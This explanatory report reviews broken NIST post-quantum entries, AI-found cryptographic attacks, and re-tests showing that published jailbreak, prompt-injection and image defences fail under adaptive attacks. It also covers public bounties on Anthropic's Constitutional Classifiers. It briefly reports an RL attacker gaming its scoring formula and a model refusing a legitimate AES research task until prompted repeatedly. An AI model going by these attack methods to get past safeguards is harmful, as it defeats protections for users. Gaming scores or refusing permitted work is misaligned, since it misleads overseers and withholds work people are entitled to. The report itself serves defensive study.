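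Bernstein's rule of counting unclear cases as unbroken affects how Kyber, the eventual winner, is classified. Kyber's designers estimated that breaking its smallest version would take about 2¹⁵¹ operations, but allowed that the true figure could be anywhere from 2¹³⁵ to 2¹⁶⁵. The lower part of this range falls below NIST's minimum. Bernstein argues that attacks have improved since then, but according to a report on the website of PQShield (2026), a company that sells post-quantum products, every version meets or exceeds its target. The dispute has little practical importance for now, since nobody could carry out even 2¹³⁵ operations, but it shows that "broken" can mean anything from a stolen key to an estimated security level below the target.

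Bernstein had a stake in the competition. He co-designed several entries, including NTRU Prime, which lost to Kyber, and he has sued NIST under the Freedom of Information Act for its records of the competition. His explanations therefore call for more caution than his count. He published the data and the programs that produced his tables, and his list of first-round breaks differs from NIST's by only three entries, for which he gives reasons.

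### Whether NIST chose worse than chance

After round one, 48 entries remained unbroken, and NIST kept 28 of them. Bernstein's table lists later breaks for ten of those 28 and for two of the 20 that NIST turned down. A random selection of 28 would have included, on average, seven of the twelve entries that were later broken.

Bernstein compared NIST with a blindfolded chimpanzee that picks 28 entries at random. In his model, every entry fails independently with the same probability. He calculated the chance of at least ten failures among the picks and no more than twelve among all the entries. It stayed below 0.75% whatever failure probability he assumed, so he rejected the idea that NIST had merely done as well as random selection.

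This figure probably makes the evidence look stronger than it is. It is so low partly because the total number of failures would often have differed from twelve, which is irrelevant to NIST's judgement. A more common test takes the twelve failures as given and calculates the probability that a random choice of 28 from the 48 would include at least ten of them, which is about 4%.

The larger problem is that the failures were not independent. Four of the ten (LAKE, LOCKER, Ouroboros-R and RQC) relied on the same branch of mathematics and were broken in the same research paper. If those four count as one design, NIST chose seven of nine failures, and a random choice would do at least as badly about 13% of the time. This is only a rough correction, since many of the unbroken entries are related too. Bernstein himself warns that the correlations make it unsafe to conclude that NIST really chooses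 worse than chance.

He does think it plausible, and suggests that NIST may have favoured fast designs, which may be less secure. But NIST's choice may also have drawn attackers to the designs it kept, leaving flaws in the rejected ones undiscovered. A little evidence now supports this second explanation. In July 2026 researchers reported that an AI model had found a working attack on KINDI, a rejected entry that Bernstein had listed as unbroken, according to *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026). If the attack works against the version submitted in 2017, the known failures rise to 34 of 69 entries and 13 of the 48 survivors. This one break would raise the chance of a random selection doing as badly as NIST's from 4% to 10%, even before any allowance for related designs, so the conclusion is not firm.

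### Whether the process worked

Defenders of the competition reply that it is meant to expose flawed entries. Schneier called the failures of 2022 "a close call" but thought they showed the process working, because attackers found the flaws before NIST issued a standard. None of the three 2024 standards has since been broken, and very few people were relying on the 33 broken entries.

This is a good defence of competitions as a way of finding flaws, but much weaker evidence that the winners are safe. Bernstein points out that any process that skips publicly broken designs will appear to have a perfect record when it makes its selection. None of the 48 designs that survived round one were known to be broken when the round ended, but about three and a half years later, 25% of them were.

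The sample of final standards is also very small. If three independent designs have all held so far, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate of such designs over the same period is 63%. ML-KEM and ML-DSA aren't independent, because both depend on the difficulty of problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions.

Schneier notes that an Israeli military unit published new techniques that weakened three finalists, Kyber, Dilithium and Saber, months before NIST made its choice. He believed this was the first time a national intelligence organisation had published such a result.

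### Rainbow and SIKE

Two of the failures came very late. Rainbow, a signature scheme first published in 2005, was a finalist and one of the most popular entries. Ward Beullens broke it in early 2022, about seventeen years after it was published. For the smallest version, his program could find the secret key from the public key in an average of 53 hours on an ordinary laptop. Anyone with that secret key could forge the owner's signature.

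In 2020 Beullens had rewritten the description of Rainbow in simpler terms, partly to make it easier for other people to attack, and had found weaknesses that reduced its security without making an attack practical. He took the key idea for the 2022 attack from this work and built on the simpler description. Rainbow's complicated presentation had probably helped to protect it, although nobody intended that.

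SIKE, an encryption scheme, had much smaller keys than most of its rivals and used a different kind of mathematics, which made it an attractive backup if lattice-based schemes failed. NIST advanced it to a fourth round in July 2022. A few weeks later, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that recovered a secret key in about an hour on a single processor core, according to a summary quoted in Schneier's *SIKE Broken* (2022). They later cut this to ten minutes. Luciano Maino and Chloe Martindale independently found a fast attack, and in 2023 Decru and Sabrina Kunzweiler recovered a key for a much larger version in eleven seconds.

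Researchers had studied the protocol underneath SIKE for eleven years, since its publication in 2011, without breaking it. The attack relied mainly on a theorem that the mathematician Ernst Kani had published in 1997, in a branch of geometry that few cryptographers knew. The theorem was available throughout those eleven years, but the people trying to break SIKE had not connected it to their problem.

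Rainbow and SIKE were broken in very different ways, and a longer competition might eventually have exposed the flaws in either. A wider range of reviewers would have helped more with SIKE, since eleven years of review by specialists with the same training may cover fewer lines of attack than one year of review by people with different training.

### AI models join the attackers

In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview, one of its AI models, had found an attack on HAWK, a signature scheme that had reached the third round of a later NIST contest for additional signature schemes two months before. According to *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption*, the model recovered working keys for a small test version in a few hours on one server. For HAWK-512, a full-size version, the attack cut the estimated number of operations needed from 2¹⁵⁰ to at most 2¹⁰⁸. That is still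 far beyond any existing computer, but well below the minimum NIST had set in the earlier competition.

As with SIKE, the attack connected existing ideas. Two researchers had proved in 2025 that a certain kind of symmetry would make schemes like HAWK much easier to attack, but nobody knew of a suitable symmetry in HAWK until the model found one. HAWK's designers helped verify the attack, and another cryptographer confirmed it within hours of publication. Separately, a team using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 attacked HAWK by a different method, with a weaker result.

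Anthropic's researchers also used the model on AES. AES-128 scrambles data in ten rounds, and cryptographers measure its safety margin by attacking versions with fewer rounds. The model improved the best seven-round attack, which had stood since 2013, by a factor of about six on the standard overall measure of the resources an attack needs. The full cipher was unaffected. Each of the two main results cost about $100,000 in computing and took roughly a week.

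None of the 33 breaks in Bernstein's count had used a quantum computer, although the competition's purpose was to find cryptography that could resist one. Bernstein suggested that quantum attacks might be too hard for people to find, or that NIST's rules had encouraged researchers to look elsewhere. On 30 November Anthropic published a more theoretical result, a quantum attack on structured lattices, which an unreleased Claude model had found. ML-KEM and ML-DSA rely on lattices of this type.

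Structured lattices contain a repeating algebraic pattern that makes keys smaller and encryption faster. The attack exploits this pattern. If n is the size of each repeating component, and the number of components stays fixed, its running time grows roughly as

n^(c × log n)

where c is a constant. Cryptographers had expected the cost to grow exponentially, so that doubling n would roughly double the number of bits of security. Under the new formula, doubling n from 256 to 512 raises the number of bits by only about a quarter.

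The formula describes growth in n, but at the sizes people use, the constants dominate. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of outside cryptographers, estimated in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations against even the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, which makes it vastly slower than attacks already known. Those standards also keep n at 256 and gain strength by adding components, so the slower growth in n does not apply to them directly.

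The panel had some time to check the drafts. Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that Anthropic shared them with outside cryptographers and the US government on 16 November, two weeks before publication. Otto adds that the panel had 21 members and that Anthropic had become somewhat less confident in the mathematics behind the two standards over the long run.

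CIRG expects somebody to improve the attack soon, but does not know whether the improvements will ever threaten real systems. It recommends continuing the move to the new standards, since a quantum computer could break RSA with far fewer operations. Ryan (2026) gives similar advice in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*. He thinks cryptographers should reassess the strength of the standards, and that organisations that hurry to replace them are more likely to make a mistake. NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

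Some of the findings were good for cryptography. Anthropic reported no improvement in attacks on unstructured lattices, which lack the repeating pattern, or in attacks with ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system. Some of its other results strengthened the theory behind unstructured lattices. The panel called this "meaningful evidence" in favour of unstructured lattices.

### The undisclosed weaknesses of December 2026

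A second set of findings concerns cryptography already in use. On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged the operators of classified and other national security systems to move faster to post-quantum encryption. It said AI companies had disclosed "recent discoveries that impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use". Tangermann (2026) quotes this wording, which is much more cautious than his headline, *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols*. On the same day the NSA and two other government bodies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat", according to Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*.

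Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI issued a joint announcement. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had independently discovered that certain cryptographic systems used on the internet are weaker than people believed. The flaws lie in the mathematics on which these systems are built, so they are as old as the systems themselves, and they have no connection with the lattice papers. The companies say that NIST's post-quantum standards are unaffected. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

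Nobody has officially named the affected systems. The main suspect is elliptic-curve cryptography, a more compact alternative to RSA from 1985. The cryptographic engineer Filippo Valsorda compared the algorithms the NSA wanted operators to list with those it still allowed, and concluded that the common 256-bit curves were probably broken or much weaker than believed. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less confident after reading the same document, because the NSA's earlier guidance already preferred larger curves and RSA with long keys, so the new advice might look the same without any new attack. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, reports that Schneier heard from a reliable source that one widely used 256-bit curve was broken, though Schneier warned that cryptographers use "broken" differently from most people.

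Outsiders therefore have very different means of judging the two AI findings. They could read the lattice papers, estimate how much computation the attack would take and publish their reasoning, but for the second finding they have only the assurances of two companies and several government agencies, who may well be right.

### How much decades of failed attacks prove

People who defend a cipher often say that experts have tried to break it for decades. The argument is sensible, but it uses years as a measure of effort. Under Littlewood and Strigini's formula, if an observer has no other information, a cipher that has survived 40 years of attack has an even chance of surviving the same amount of effort again. At a constant rate of effort, that means another 40 years. If AI models could do the same amount of searching in one year, the cipher would have an even chance of being broken within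 that year.

No one knows how much human effort a given amount of machine effort can replace, and the first results suggest that it varies. For the seven-round attack on AES, the model's first response was a refusal on the grounds that there was nothing easy to find in such a heavily studied cipher. A researcher needed three prompts over three days to get it to attempt the task. The resulting improvement was modest, so the first response wasn't far wrong. HAWK, which was much newer, lost far more of its claimed security.

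The age of the mathematics is also an imperfect guide. Schneier wrote in 2022 that post-quantum entries kept failing because researchers had not studied their core problems nearly as much as factoring. The fates of Rainbow and SIKE fit that explanation. But if Valsorda is right, a system from 1985 that had protected a large part of the internet has now weakened too, while the much younger lattice standards have so far held. In *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (SMBlog, 2026), computer scientist Steven Bellovin notes that people have studied factoring for about 350 years, and he infers from the NSA's continued acceptance of RSA that AI models have made no progress on factoring.

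A failed AI attack on a cryptographic system could be better evidence of its security than another decade without a reported break, if outsiders learn about the attempt. Hurst is enthusiastic about AI-assisted mathematics because it can test assumptions that security proofs take for granted. CIRG asks AI companies to report what they tried, which systems withstood the attacks and how much effort they spent on each.

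This openness may become harder to maintain. Soghoian cites a Reuters report of 6 December that the NSA had already shut down the companies' AI research on cryptography and had proposed rules for any future work, including security clearances and a "first look" at findings. Anthropic and OpenAI cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. If only the government and a few companies can see the results, the public loses much of what made the open competitions useful.

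Several of these writers conclude that organisations should prepare to replace any cipher quickly. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, says the real measure of readiness is this agility, "not faith in any single algorithm". CIRG also encourages hybrids, which combine two schemes so that an attacker must break both. Major browsers already use a hybrid that pairs ML-KEM with a 256-bit elliptic curve of the kind Valsorda distrusts. If he is right, much of the hybrid's protection now comes from ML-KEM alone.

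## Re-tests of published machine-learning defences

In NIST's competitions, rival teams have a reason to attack each other's ciphers. By contrast, the designers of AI safeguards usually test their own work and describe it in a paper, which a few reviewers read, normally without attacking the safeguard. Since 2017, several groups of researchers have tried to break defences that had passed this kind of review. They have nearly always succeeded, although their results are weaker evidence about defences that nobody has re-tested.

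### Adversarial examples and the re-test

This work began with image classifiers, which are programs that assign a label to a picture. To make an adversarial example for a classifier f from a picture x with the correct label y, an attacker looks for an alteration δ such that

f(x + δ) ≠ y, where the size of δ is at most ε

The threat model includes the limit ε, which is normally small enough that a person would hardly notice the change. Attackers usually search using the gradient, which measures how much the classifier's error would grow or shrink if each pixel became slightly brighter. They change the pixels in whichever direction increases the error, recalculate the gradient and repeat.

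*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes three common kinds of defence: training the classifier on adversarial examples, adding a second program that detects and rejects them, and cleaning every picture before classifying it.

In a re-test, researchers take a published defence, using its designers' code if they can get it, and keep the paper's limits on the attacker. They study how the defence works, write an attack aimed at that mechanism, and measure the success rate again.

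*Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) explains that one adversarial example within the stated limit refutes a certified defence's guarantee, but not a measured claim such as "95% correct under attack", which already allows for failures. Re-testers therefore check measured claims by comparing rates.

The original figures may also be accurate. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), which re-tested several defences against jailbreaks, describes its results as coming from a harder test, not as correcting the earlier papers. If a paper reports that a fixed list of attacks succeeded 2% of the time, a later result of 96% with different attacks does not make the 2% wrong. But designers publish such figures as evidence that a defence is reliable, and the later result shows that it is not.

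### Image defences from 2017 to 2020

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner tested ten detection methods from seven papers. According to *Detecting Adversarial Image Examples in Deep Networks with Adaptive Noise Reduction* (2017), these were the recent methods they could find, and they had to rebuild seven that had no public code. Each detector relied on a property that seemed to distinguish adversarial examples from ordinary pictures. Carlini and Wagner designed attacks that took the property into account, and all ten detectors failed. They concluded that these properties were not inherent to adversarial examples.

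In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner looked at nine defences accepted at a single conference. Seven relied on what the researchers called obfuscated gradients (*TriShieldRAG*, 2026). The team broke six of the seven completely, reducing the classifiers' accuracy under attack to below 10%, and broke the seventh partly.

Obfuscated gradients make a classifier hard to attack by the usual method without making it any more accurate. Suppose a defence rounds the brightness of each pixel to one of ten levels before classifying the picture. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero and gives an attack no direction to follow. The designers see a standard attack fail and report a strong defence. But the pictures that would fool the classifier still exist, and an attacker who estimates the gradient in some other way can find them.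 A defence can also obstruct the usual attack by changing the input at random, which makes the gradient noisy, or by using very long calculations, which can shrink the gradient to nothing.

A simple check for this fault is to raise ε, the limit on how much the attacker may change a picture. With no limit, the attacker can turn any picture into a plain grey square, from which no classifier can recover the original label. A working attack should therefore approach 100% success as ε grows. If its success rate levels off well below that, the attack program is failing and the test provides little evidence about the defence.

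By 2020 many designers had accepted this criticism and were trying adaptive attacks on their own work. Florian Tramèr, Carlini and two colleagues re-tested thirteen such defences and broke all of them. This is more troubling than the earlier results because the designers knew what kind of test to run. Their tests fell short probably because designers can stop when an attack on their own defence fails, whereas re-testers take the failure as a reason to try another.

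### Twelve defences for language models

When chatbots became popular, researchers developed new defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, and mostly went back to testing them on fixed lists of attacks. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) re-tested eight defences for AI agents, systems that act on a user's behalf with tools such as e-mail. The researchers' adaptive attacks got past all eight, consistently succeeding more than 50% of the time.

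The largest re-test of this kind came in October 2025 from Nasr and colleagues, a team of fourteen that included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They chose twelve defences of four types:

- Prompting defences (Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO) add instructions or markings to the text that the model receives.
- Training defences (Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign) adjust the model itself using examples of attacks.
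- Filters (Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor) use a separate program to flag suspicious text.
- Secret-knowledge defences (Data Sentinel and MELON) run a hidden check that the attacker is not supposed to know about.

The team chose from four kinds of attack, using whichever seemed most likely to work against each defence. Gradient attacks adapt the method used on images. In reinforcement learning, an AI model proposes attacks, receives a score for each and is trained to score higher. In the search attack, an AI model repeatedly rewrites the most promising earlier attempts. In the fourth kind, people devise the attacks.

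Seven of the defences are directly comparable because the researchers ran them with the same model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, on AgentDojo, a simulated workplace for testing agents. The fixed attack below comes with AgentDojo, and the search attack had up to 800 attempts per scenario.

| Defence | Fixed attack succeeds | Search attack succeeds | Ordinary tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
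| None | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 58% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 39% |

The other five defences did no better. MetaSecAlign's designers had reported that AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time, but the search attack succeeded 96% of the time. Reinforcement learning reached 98% against RPO and 100% against Circuit Breakers, and it succeeded in every case the team tried against StruQ. Data Sentinel's designers had reported that it missed almost no attacks, but the team bypassed it every time. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) reports that another team, Leo Schwinn and Simon Geisler, also reached 100% against Circuit Breakers after making only three changes to an attack that the defence's designers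 had used.

The usual summary, that attack success rises from near 0% to over 90%, also does not fit all of the table. With Gemini, four of the seven defences hardly reduced the success of even the fixed attack. Spotlighting's much-quoted 1% is mostly due to the underlying model in that test, MetaSecAlign, which let through only 5% of fixed attacks without Spotlighting.

Some defences helped in some cases. With OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, the search attack succeeded 75% of the time with no added defence, 49% with PIGuard and 47% with Spotlighting. The reduction looks real, although the test used only 80 scenarios and the search varied a good deal from run to run. Nasr and colleagues expected a larger budget to overcome it.

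Their search attack also received each filter's confidence score after every attempt, an advantage few real attackers would have. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, re-tested ten defences with a much weaker attacker, which learned only whether an attack had worked and revised it six times. PIGuard stopped every fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, but the adaptive attacker succeeded 28% of the time, compared with 52% without a defence. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, it succeeded against PIGuard 4.6% of the time. A company worried about opportunistic attackers might reasonably want that protection, but PIGuard also reduced the completion rate for ordinary tasks by between a quarter and a half.

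Anyone who can download a model can try to remove its safety training by training it further on harmful material. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) surveyed 15 defences designed to prevent this and developed one adaptive attack that broke every type. The defences made the harmful behaviour harder to reach but did not remove it, much as obfuscated gradients hide mistakes that a classifier still makes.

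### Human and automated attackers

For their human attacks, Nasr and colleagues ran an online contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Contestants tried to hijack agents in 40 challenges and could watch each agent's actions as it responded. Nobody told them which defences were in place. At least one person succeeded in each challenge, although in three of the defended ones the share of successful submissions rounds to 0.0%.

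The researchers could compare the contestants with the automated search in 29 scenarios. People succeeded in all 29, while the search succeeded in 20 (69%). This suggests that automated testing alone would miss many weaknesses, but it doesn't show that a typical person is better than the search. The researchers counted a human success if anyone succeeded, and up to about 500 people tried each scenario, while the search had one run. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search.

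The contest is also a poor guide to how much each defence helped. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9% of submissions succeeded with no defence and 24% with PromptGuard. PromptGuard probably didn't make the model easier to attack. Contestants varied in skill and put more effort into some challenges than others. They also won prizes for shortening attacks that already worked, which would add to the successes.

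In one test, the reinforcement-learning attacker got high scores by exploiting the scoring formula, so those scores were not evidence about the defence. The researchers therefore checked all the successful attacks by hand.

### Faulty measurements

A defence can also look strong because its designers measured the wrong thing. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) studied guardrails, which are filters placed in front of a chatbot. A harmful request can fail because the guardrail blocks it or because the chatbot refuses it, and papers usually report the two combined. The researchers separated them by counting the guardrail's standard refusal message, which appears only when the guardrail blocks something.

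Researchers tested one text guardrail with two chatbots, using 100 harmful prompts at a time. When the prompts were sent inside pictures, the guardrail blocked none of them. When they were sent as disguised text, it blocked 28 to 30 and the chatbot refused another 34 to 44, so the guardrail accounted for 41 to 45% of all refusals.

In the third test the researchers gave the guardrail the original, undisguised request, while the chatbot still received the disguised one. The guardrail blocked 98 prompts and its share rose to 99%. A real guardrail would not have this information, because attackers do not supply a plain copy of a disguised request. Yet published evaluations have used this set-up, apparently by accident. The reference software for one defence stores a single version of each prompt and passes it to every stage, and the researchers found the same limitation in four other testing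 programs. The largest measured benefit of that defence, a 63-point fall in attack success, shrank to a statistically insignificant 3 points when the defence received only what an attacker would send.

The chatbots' own refusals may have been enough to keep them safe, so these results do not show that they were unsafe. But a buyer who moves the guardrail to a less cautious chatbot could lose most of the protection. Ma and colleagues had the same problem with Claude Haiku 4.5, which resisted all but 0.3% of the fixed attacks on its own, so any defence added to it would have appeared nearly perfect.

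In a model-inversion attack, someone with access to a face-recognition model tries to reconstruct recognisable faces of the people whose photographs trained it. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, found that designers of defences had generally tested them against a standard attack with fixed settings, even when the defence interfered with the calculations the attack depended on. The researchers tested nine defences, three models built with ordinary training techniques and one undefended model. Simple changes to the attack's settings raised its success rate by a factor of 1.16 to 6.59 on one standard set of faces.

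The largest increase was for a defence called NegLS, from 10.5% to 69.2%. NegLS still had some effect, since the better attack reached 96.9% against the undefended model, up from 82.3%. The defence's apparent benefit fell from about 72 percentage points to 28.

The result also depended on which program judged whether a reconstructed face was recognisable. For one model, the usual judging program recognised 43% of the reconstructions, while a program trained in a different way recognised 90% of the same images.

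Standard attack programs can optimise for the wrong goal. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) discusses image defences that add spare labels to a classifier. The usual attacks count pushing a picture towards a spare label as a success, although this does the defender no harm. They therefore never search for the alterations that would cause a real mistake, and the defence gets a better score than it should.

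### AI agents that break defences

Re-tests take a lot of skilled work, so researchers have tried to automate them with AI agents. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini and colleagues gave agents the paper and code for each of 51 versions of published image defences and asked them to produce adversarial examples. They also included 24 defences rewritten as teaching exercises. An agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the exercises but only 13% of the real defences. The best agent on real defences broke 21%.

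The gap seems to come mostly from the state of the code. The exercises also used defences from the research literature, but in short, tidy programs, whereas researchers' own code is often badly documented. In the published version of the benchmark, from July 2025, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) reported success rates of 30% for Claude Opus 4 and 37% for a group of agents whose successes they combined.

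Those figures are well over a year old and almost certainly understate what agents can do now. *Claudini* (2026) describes a harder task, in which agents had to invent better general-purpose attack programs instead of breaking one defence at a time. The main agent, based on Claude Opus 4.6, started with 33 earlier methods and could repeatedly write and test new ones without human help. Against an OpenAI model that screens messages for safety, its best method succeeded on 80% of 40 new dangerous requests, compared with 48% for the best earlier method. Against the largest version of MetaSecAlign, agent-written methods had a 100% success rate, compared with 82% for the best earlier automated method, even though the agent had developed them only on other models.

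The agents made most of their progress by combining and adjusting known techniques, and they did much worse without the library. This limits what the experiment shows about originality, but it matters less for testing defences, because people also broke most of the earlier defences with variations on known attacks.

*Claudini* proposes that designers use this kind of automated attack as the minimum test for any new defence. This test would be cheap compared with hiring experts and would probably have exposed many of the failures described above before publication. Nasr and colleagues warn, however, that designers should not make surviving an automated attack their goal, because it is necessary for a good defence but not sufficient.

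Designers also still decide which results to publish. *APEX* (2026) presents a new defence for agents and reports that no adaptive attack succeeded against it on two benchmarks. Its designers also tried AutoDojo's attacker on a third benchmark, where it did little better than the original fixed attacks. They left this test out of their reported stress tests, explaining openly that it added too little pressure. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the attacker was too weak or the system was strong, and publishing the numbers would have helped.

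### How far the failure rates generalise

Re-tests that broke ten out of ten, thirteen out of thirteen and twelve out of twelve defences may overstate how often published defences fail. Re-testers choose their targets and may pick defences that look breakable. They also have little reason to publish a failed attempt to break one.

Academic incentives make the selection stronger. Carlini and colleagues note that academics do not usually consider breaking one defence a research contribution, so published papers tend to break eight, nine, ten or thirteen at once. Someone who tried ten defences and broke only two might never write it up.

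The two oldest studies are least affected by this problem. Carlini and Wagner tested all the recent detectors they could find, and the 2018 team tested every defence at the conference it examined that claimed to resist white-box attackers and had no mathematical guarantee. The 2018 result, seven failures out of nine, is therefore the closest this literature has to a base rate. But nine is a small number, and if those defences were a random sample of similar work, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 97%.

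When Carlini and colleagues assembled their benchmark, they searched more than 600,000 papers and found 1,652 that seemed to propose or discuss defences against adversarial examples. They counted just over thirty published defences that later work had shown to be ineffective, which is about 2% of 1,652. Most of the rest have no published re-test.

Many published defences may never be re-tested. In one study, researchers selected 211 papers with public code and sufficiently varied designs, but after a few hours' work on each, they could get the code to run for only 46. Most failures had mundane causes, such as outdated software and missing instructions.

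The 2025 study left out some defences that would probably have held. Nasr and colleagues skipped designs such as CaMeL, in which an agent plans its actions before reading any untrusted text, because their attack was bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. The twelve defences they tested also included few of companies' own safeguards, such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which outsiders have attacked in public contests. The failure of all twelve therefore doesn't show that every defence would fail.

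### What survived

The best-known survivor of the image re-tests is adversarial training in the form that Aleksander Madry and colleagues published in 2018. Earlier versions trained a classifier on a stock of ready-made adversarial examples. Madry's version searches for the most damaging alteration to each picture during training, and starts the search again as the classifier improves. In symbols, training looks for the settings θ that achieve

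min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where L measures the classifier's error and δ may be no larger than ε. The inner "max" is an attack, and the outer "min" adjusts the classifier to resist it.

The method's designers claimed only modest protection. On a standard set of small photographs, the classifier labelled about 87% of ordinary pictures correctly and about 46% under attack, when each colour value could change by up to 8 levels out of 256. Years of stronger attacks have lowered the second figure only to about 44%, so the designers had measured the method's weakness correctly. The protection applies to the kind of alteration used in training, and a classifier that fails on more than half of the attacked pictures is far from secure.

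This probably explains why Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign did so badly, even though their designers also trained them on attacks. Nasr and colleagues compare them with early image defences that learned from a fixed or weak set of examples. Repeating a strong search throughout training is much harder with text, because small changes in wording have unpredictable effects and existing search methods are slow.

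The most successful defences for agents restrict what the agent can do. Some fix its permitted actions using only the user's request, and others track where each piece of information came from, so that text from a stranger's web page can't determine where the agent sends money. Ma and colleagues tested four of these defences and judged CaMeL the most effective overall. Against the other three, Progent, DRIFT and ROPE, neither fixed nor adaptive attacks succeeded more than 11% of the time in any category of task. Several of the researchers had designed ROPE themselves, so an independent test of it would be useful.

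Most of the broken defences relied on recognising an attack by its appearance, which an attacker can keep changing until something works. Adversarial training and these restrictions do not rely on this. However, the defences that held up also reduce normal performance. Adversarial training makes a classifier less accurate on ordinary pictures, and CaMeL caused the largest loss of completed tasks on four of the five models in the test. DRIFT reduced task completion by 18 percentage points on one model and 25 on another, while Progent and ROPE reduced it by at most 7.

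Restricting an agent works best when the user gives exact instructions. If a user asks an agent to pay a particular bill, the system can rule out every other action in advance. But if the user asks it to do everything on a to-do list stored on a web page, the actions depend on the page, so the system must either refuse much of the job or trust the page. These designs also do little to prevent jailbreaks, where the user is the attacker.

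## Public contests and bounties

A company can also invite the public to attack its product and offer a prize for success. A successful attack shows that the product can fail, but it is much harder to draw a conclusion if nobody succeeds.

### What an unclaimed prize measures

A contest measures how much effort people spend, under set rules, before the first success. The rule of three applies to hours of work as well as to attempts, as long as successes come at a steady average rate. If entrants work for 3,000 hours and nobody wins, the organiser can be 95% confident that a win takes at least 1,000 hours of such work on average, which is two and a half weeks for a team of ten working full time.

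This calculation treats every hour as equal, which Schneier (1998) doubted in *The Fallacy of Cracking Contests*, an essay in his newsletter *Crypto-Gram*. He asked whether ten people who each work 100 hours have done 1,000 hours of analysis or have all tried the same things, and whether entrants are even competent.

Schneier also complained that organisers define winning too narrowly. In the mid-1980s the designers of a cipher called FEAL published an encrypted file and offered a prize to the first person who recovered the message. Nobody won, although cryptographers repeatedly broke FEAL by other methods. The contest gave entrants only the encrypted text, whereas cryptographers normally assume that an attacker also has some of the original messages.

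His last objection was that good analysts did better with paid work or with research they could publish. At $125 an hour, which he considered a conservative rate, $10,000 paid for two weeks of a competent analyst's time, too little even to read through the code. An entrant might also find nothing or lose to somebody faster.

Schneier made exceptions for a few contests, including one for Twofish, a cipher he had helped design. His team published the whole design and offered $10,000 for the best criticism of it, however little damage that criticism did. So his argument applies mainly to contests with bad rules, and three later cases show how much the rules matter.

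### Two contests for one AI safeguard

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are filters that check a user's messages and the chatbot's replies, and stop a reply partway through if it looks dangerous. Anthropic trains them on examples that an AI model generates from a written list of permitted and forbidden topics. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a bounty programme in which invited outsiders attacked a prototype. Anthropic's public announcement, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), gives the results of a later demo that anyone could attack.

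| | 2024 bounty | February 2025 demo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Entrants | 183 active, out of 405 invited | 339 who passed at least one question |
| Length | Two months | One week |
| Estimated effort | 4,720 hours (90% range 3,242 to 7,417) | 3,700 hours |
| Questions | Ten, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Eight, on chemical weapons |
| Feedback | One retry, after learning which answers had passed | An automatic grader, available throughout |
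| Top prize | $15,000 | $20,000, offered from the third day |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | One, plus a borderline case |

The "over 3,000 hours" that people usually quote for the bounty is the cautious end of the estimate.

The two contests tested different systems. The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chatbot site, which made it far too strict to sell. Anthropic then improved the method, and a newer version raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations. The demo used the newer method. It held for five days, but four entrants got through all eight questions on the sixth and seventh days.

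The results do not show that the second system was weaker, despite the opposite headlines. If the prototype had been as easy to break as the demo system, at one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours, it would still have had about a 28% chance of surviving 4,720 hours. The 3,700-hour figure also leaves out time spent by people who failed the first question. Including them, 13,960 people spent more than 10,000 hours on the demo. At one success per 10,000 hours, the prototype's chance of surviving would rise to 62%.

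### What counted as a universal jailbreak

Sharma and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as a method that reliably gets detailed answers to the vast majority of dangerous questions in a field. They concentrate on these because a beginner trying to make a weapon needs help with many steps and cannot tell good advice from bad. In the bounty, an answer passed if its score for detail was at least half that of a typical answer from a model without safeguards. A single method had to pass on all ten questions, and none of the 113 reports contained one that did. Nine reports passed on more than six questions, but none passed on more than five when the researchers required full detail.

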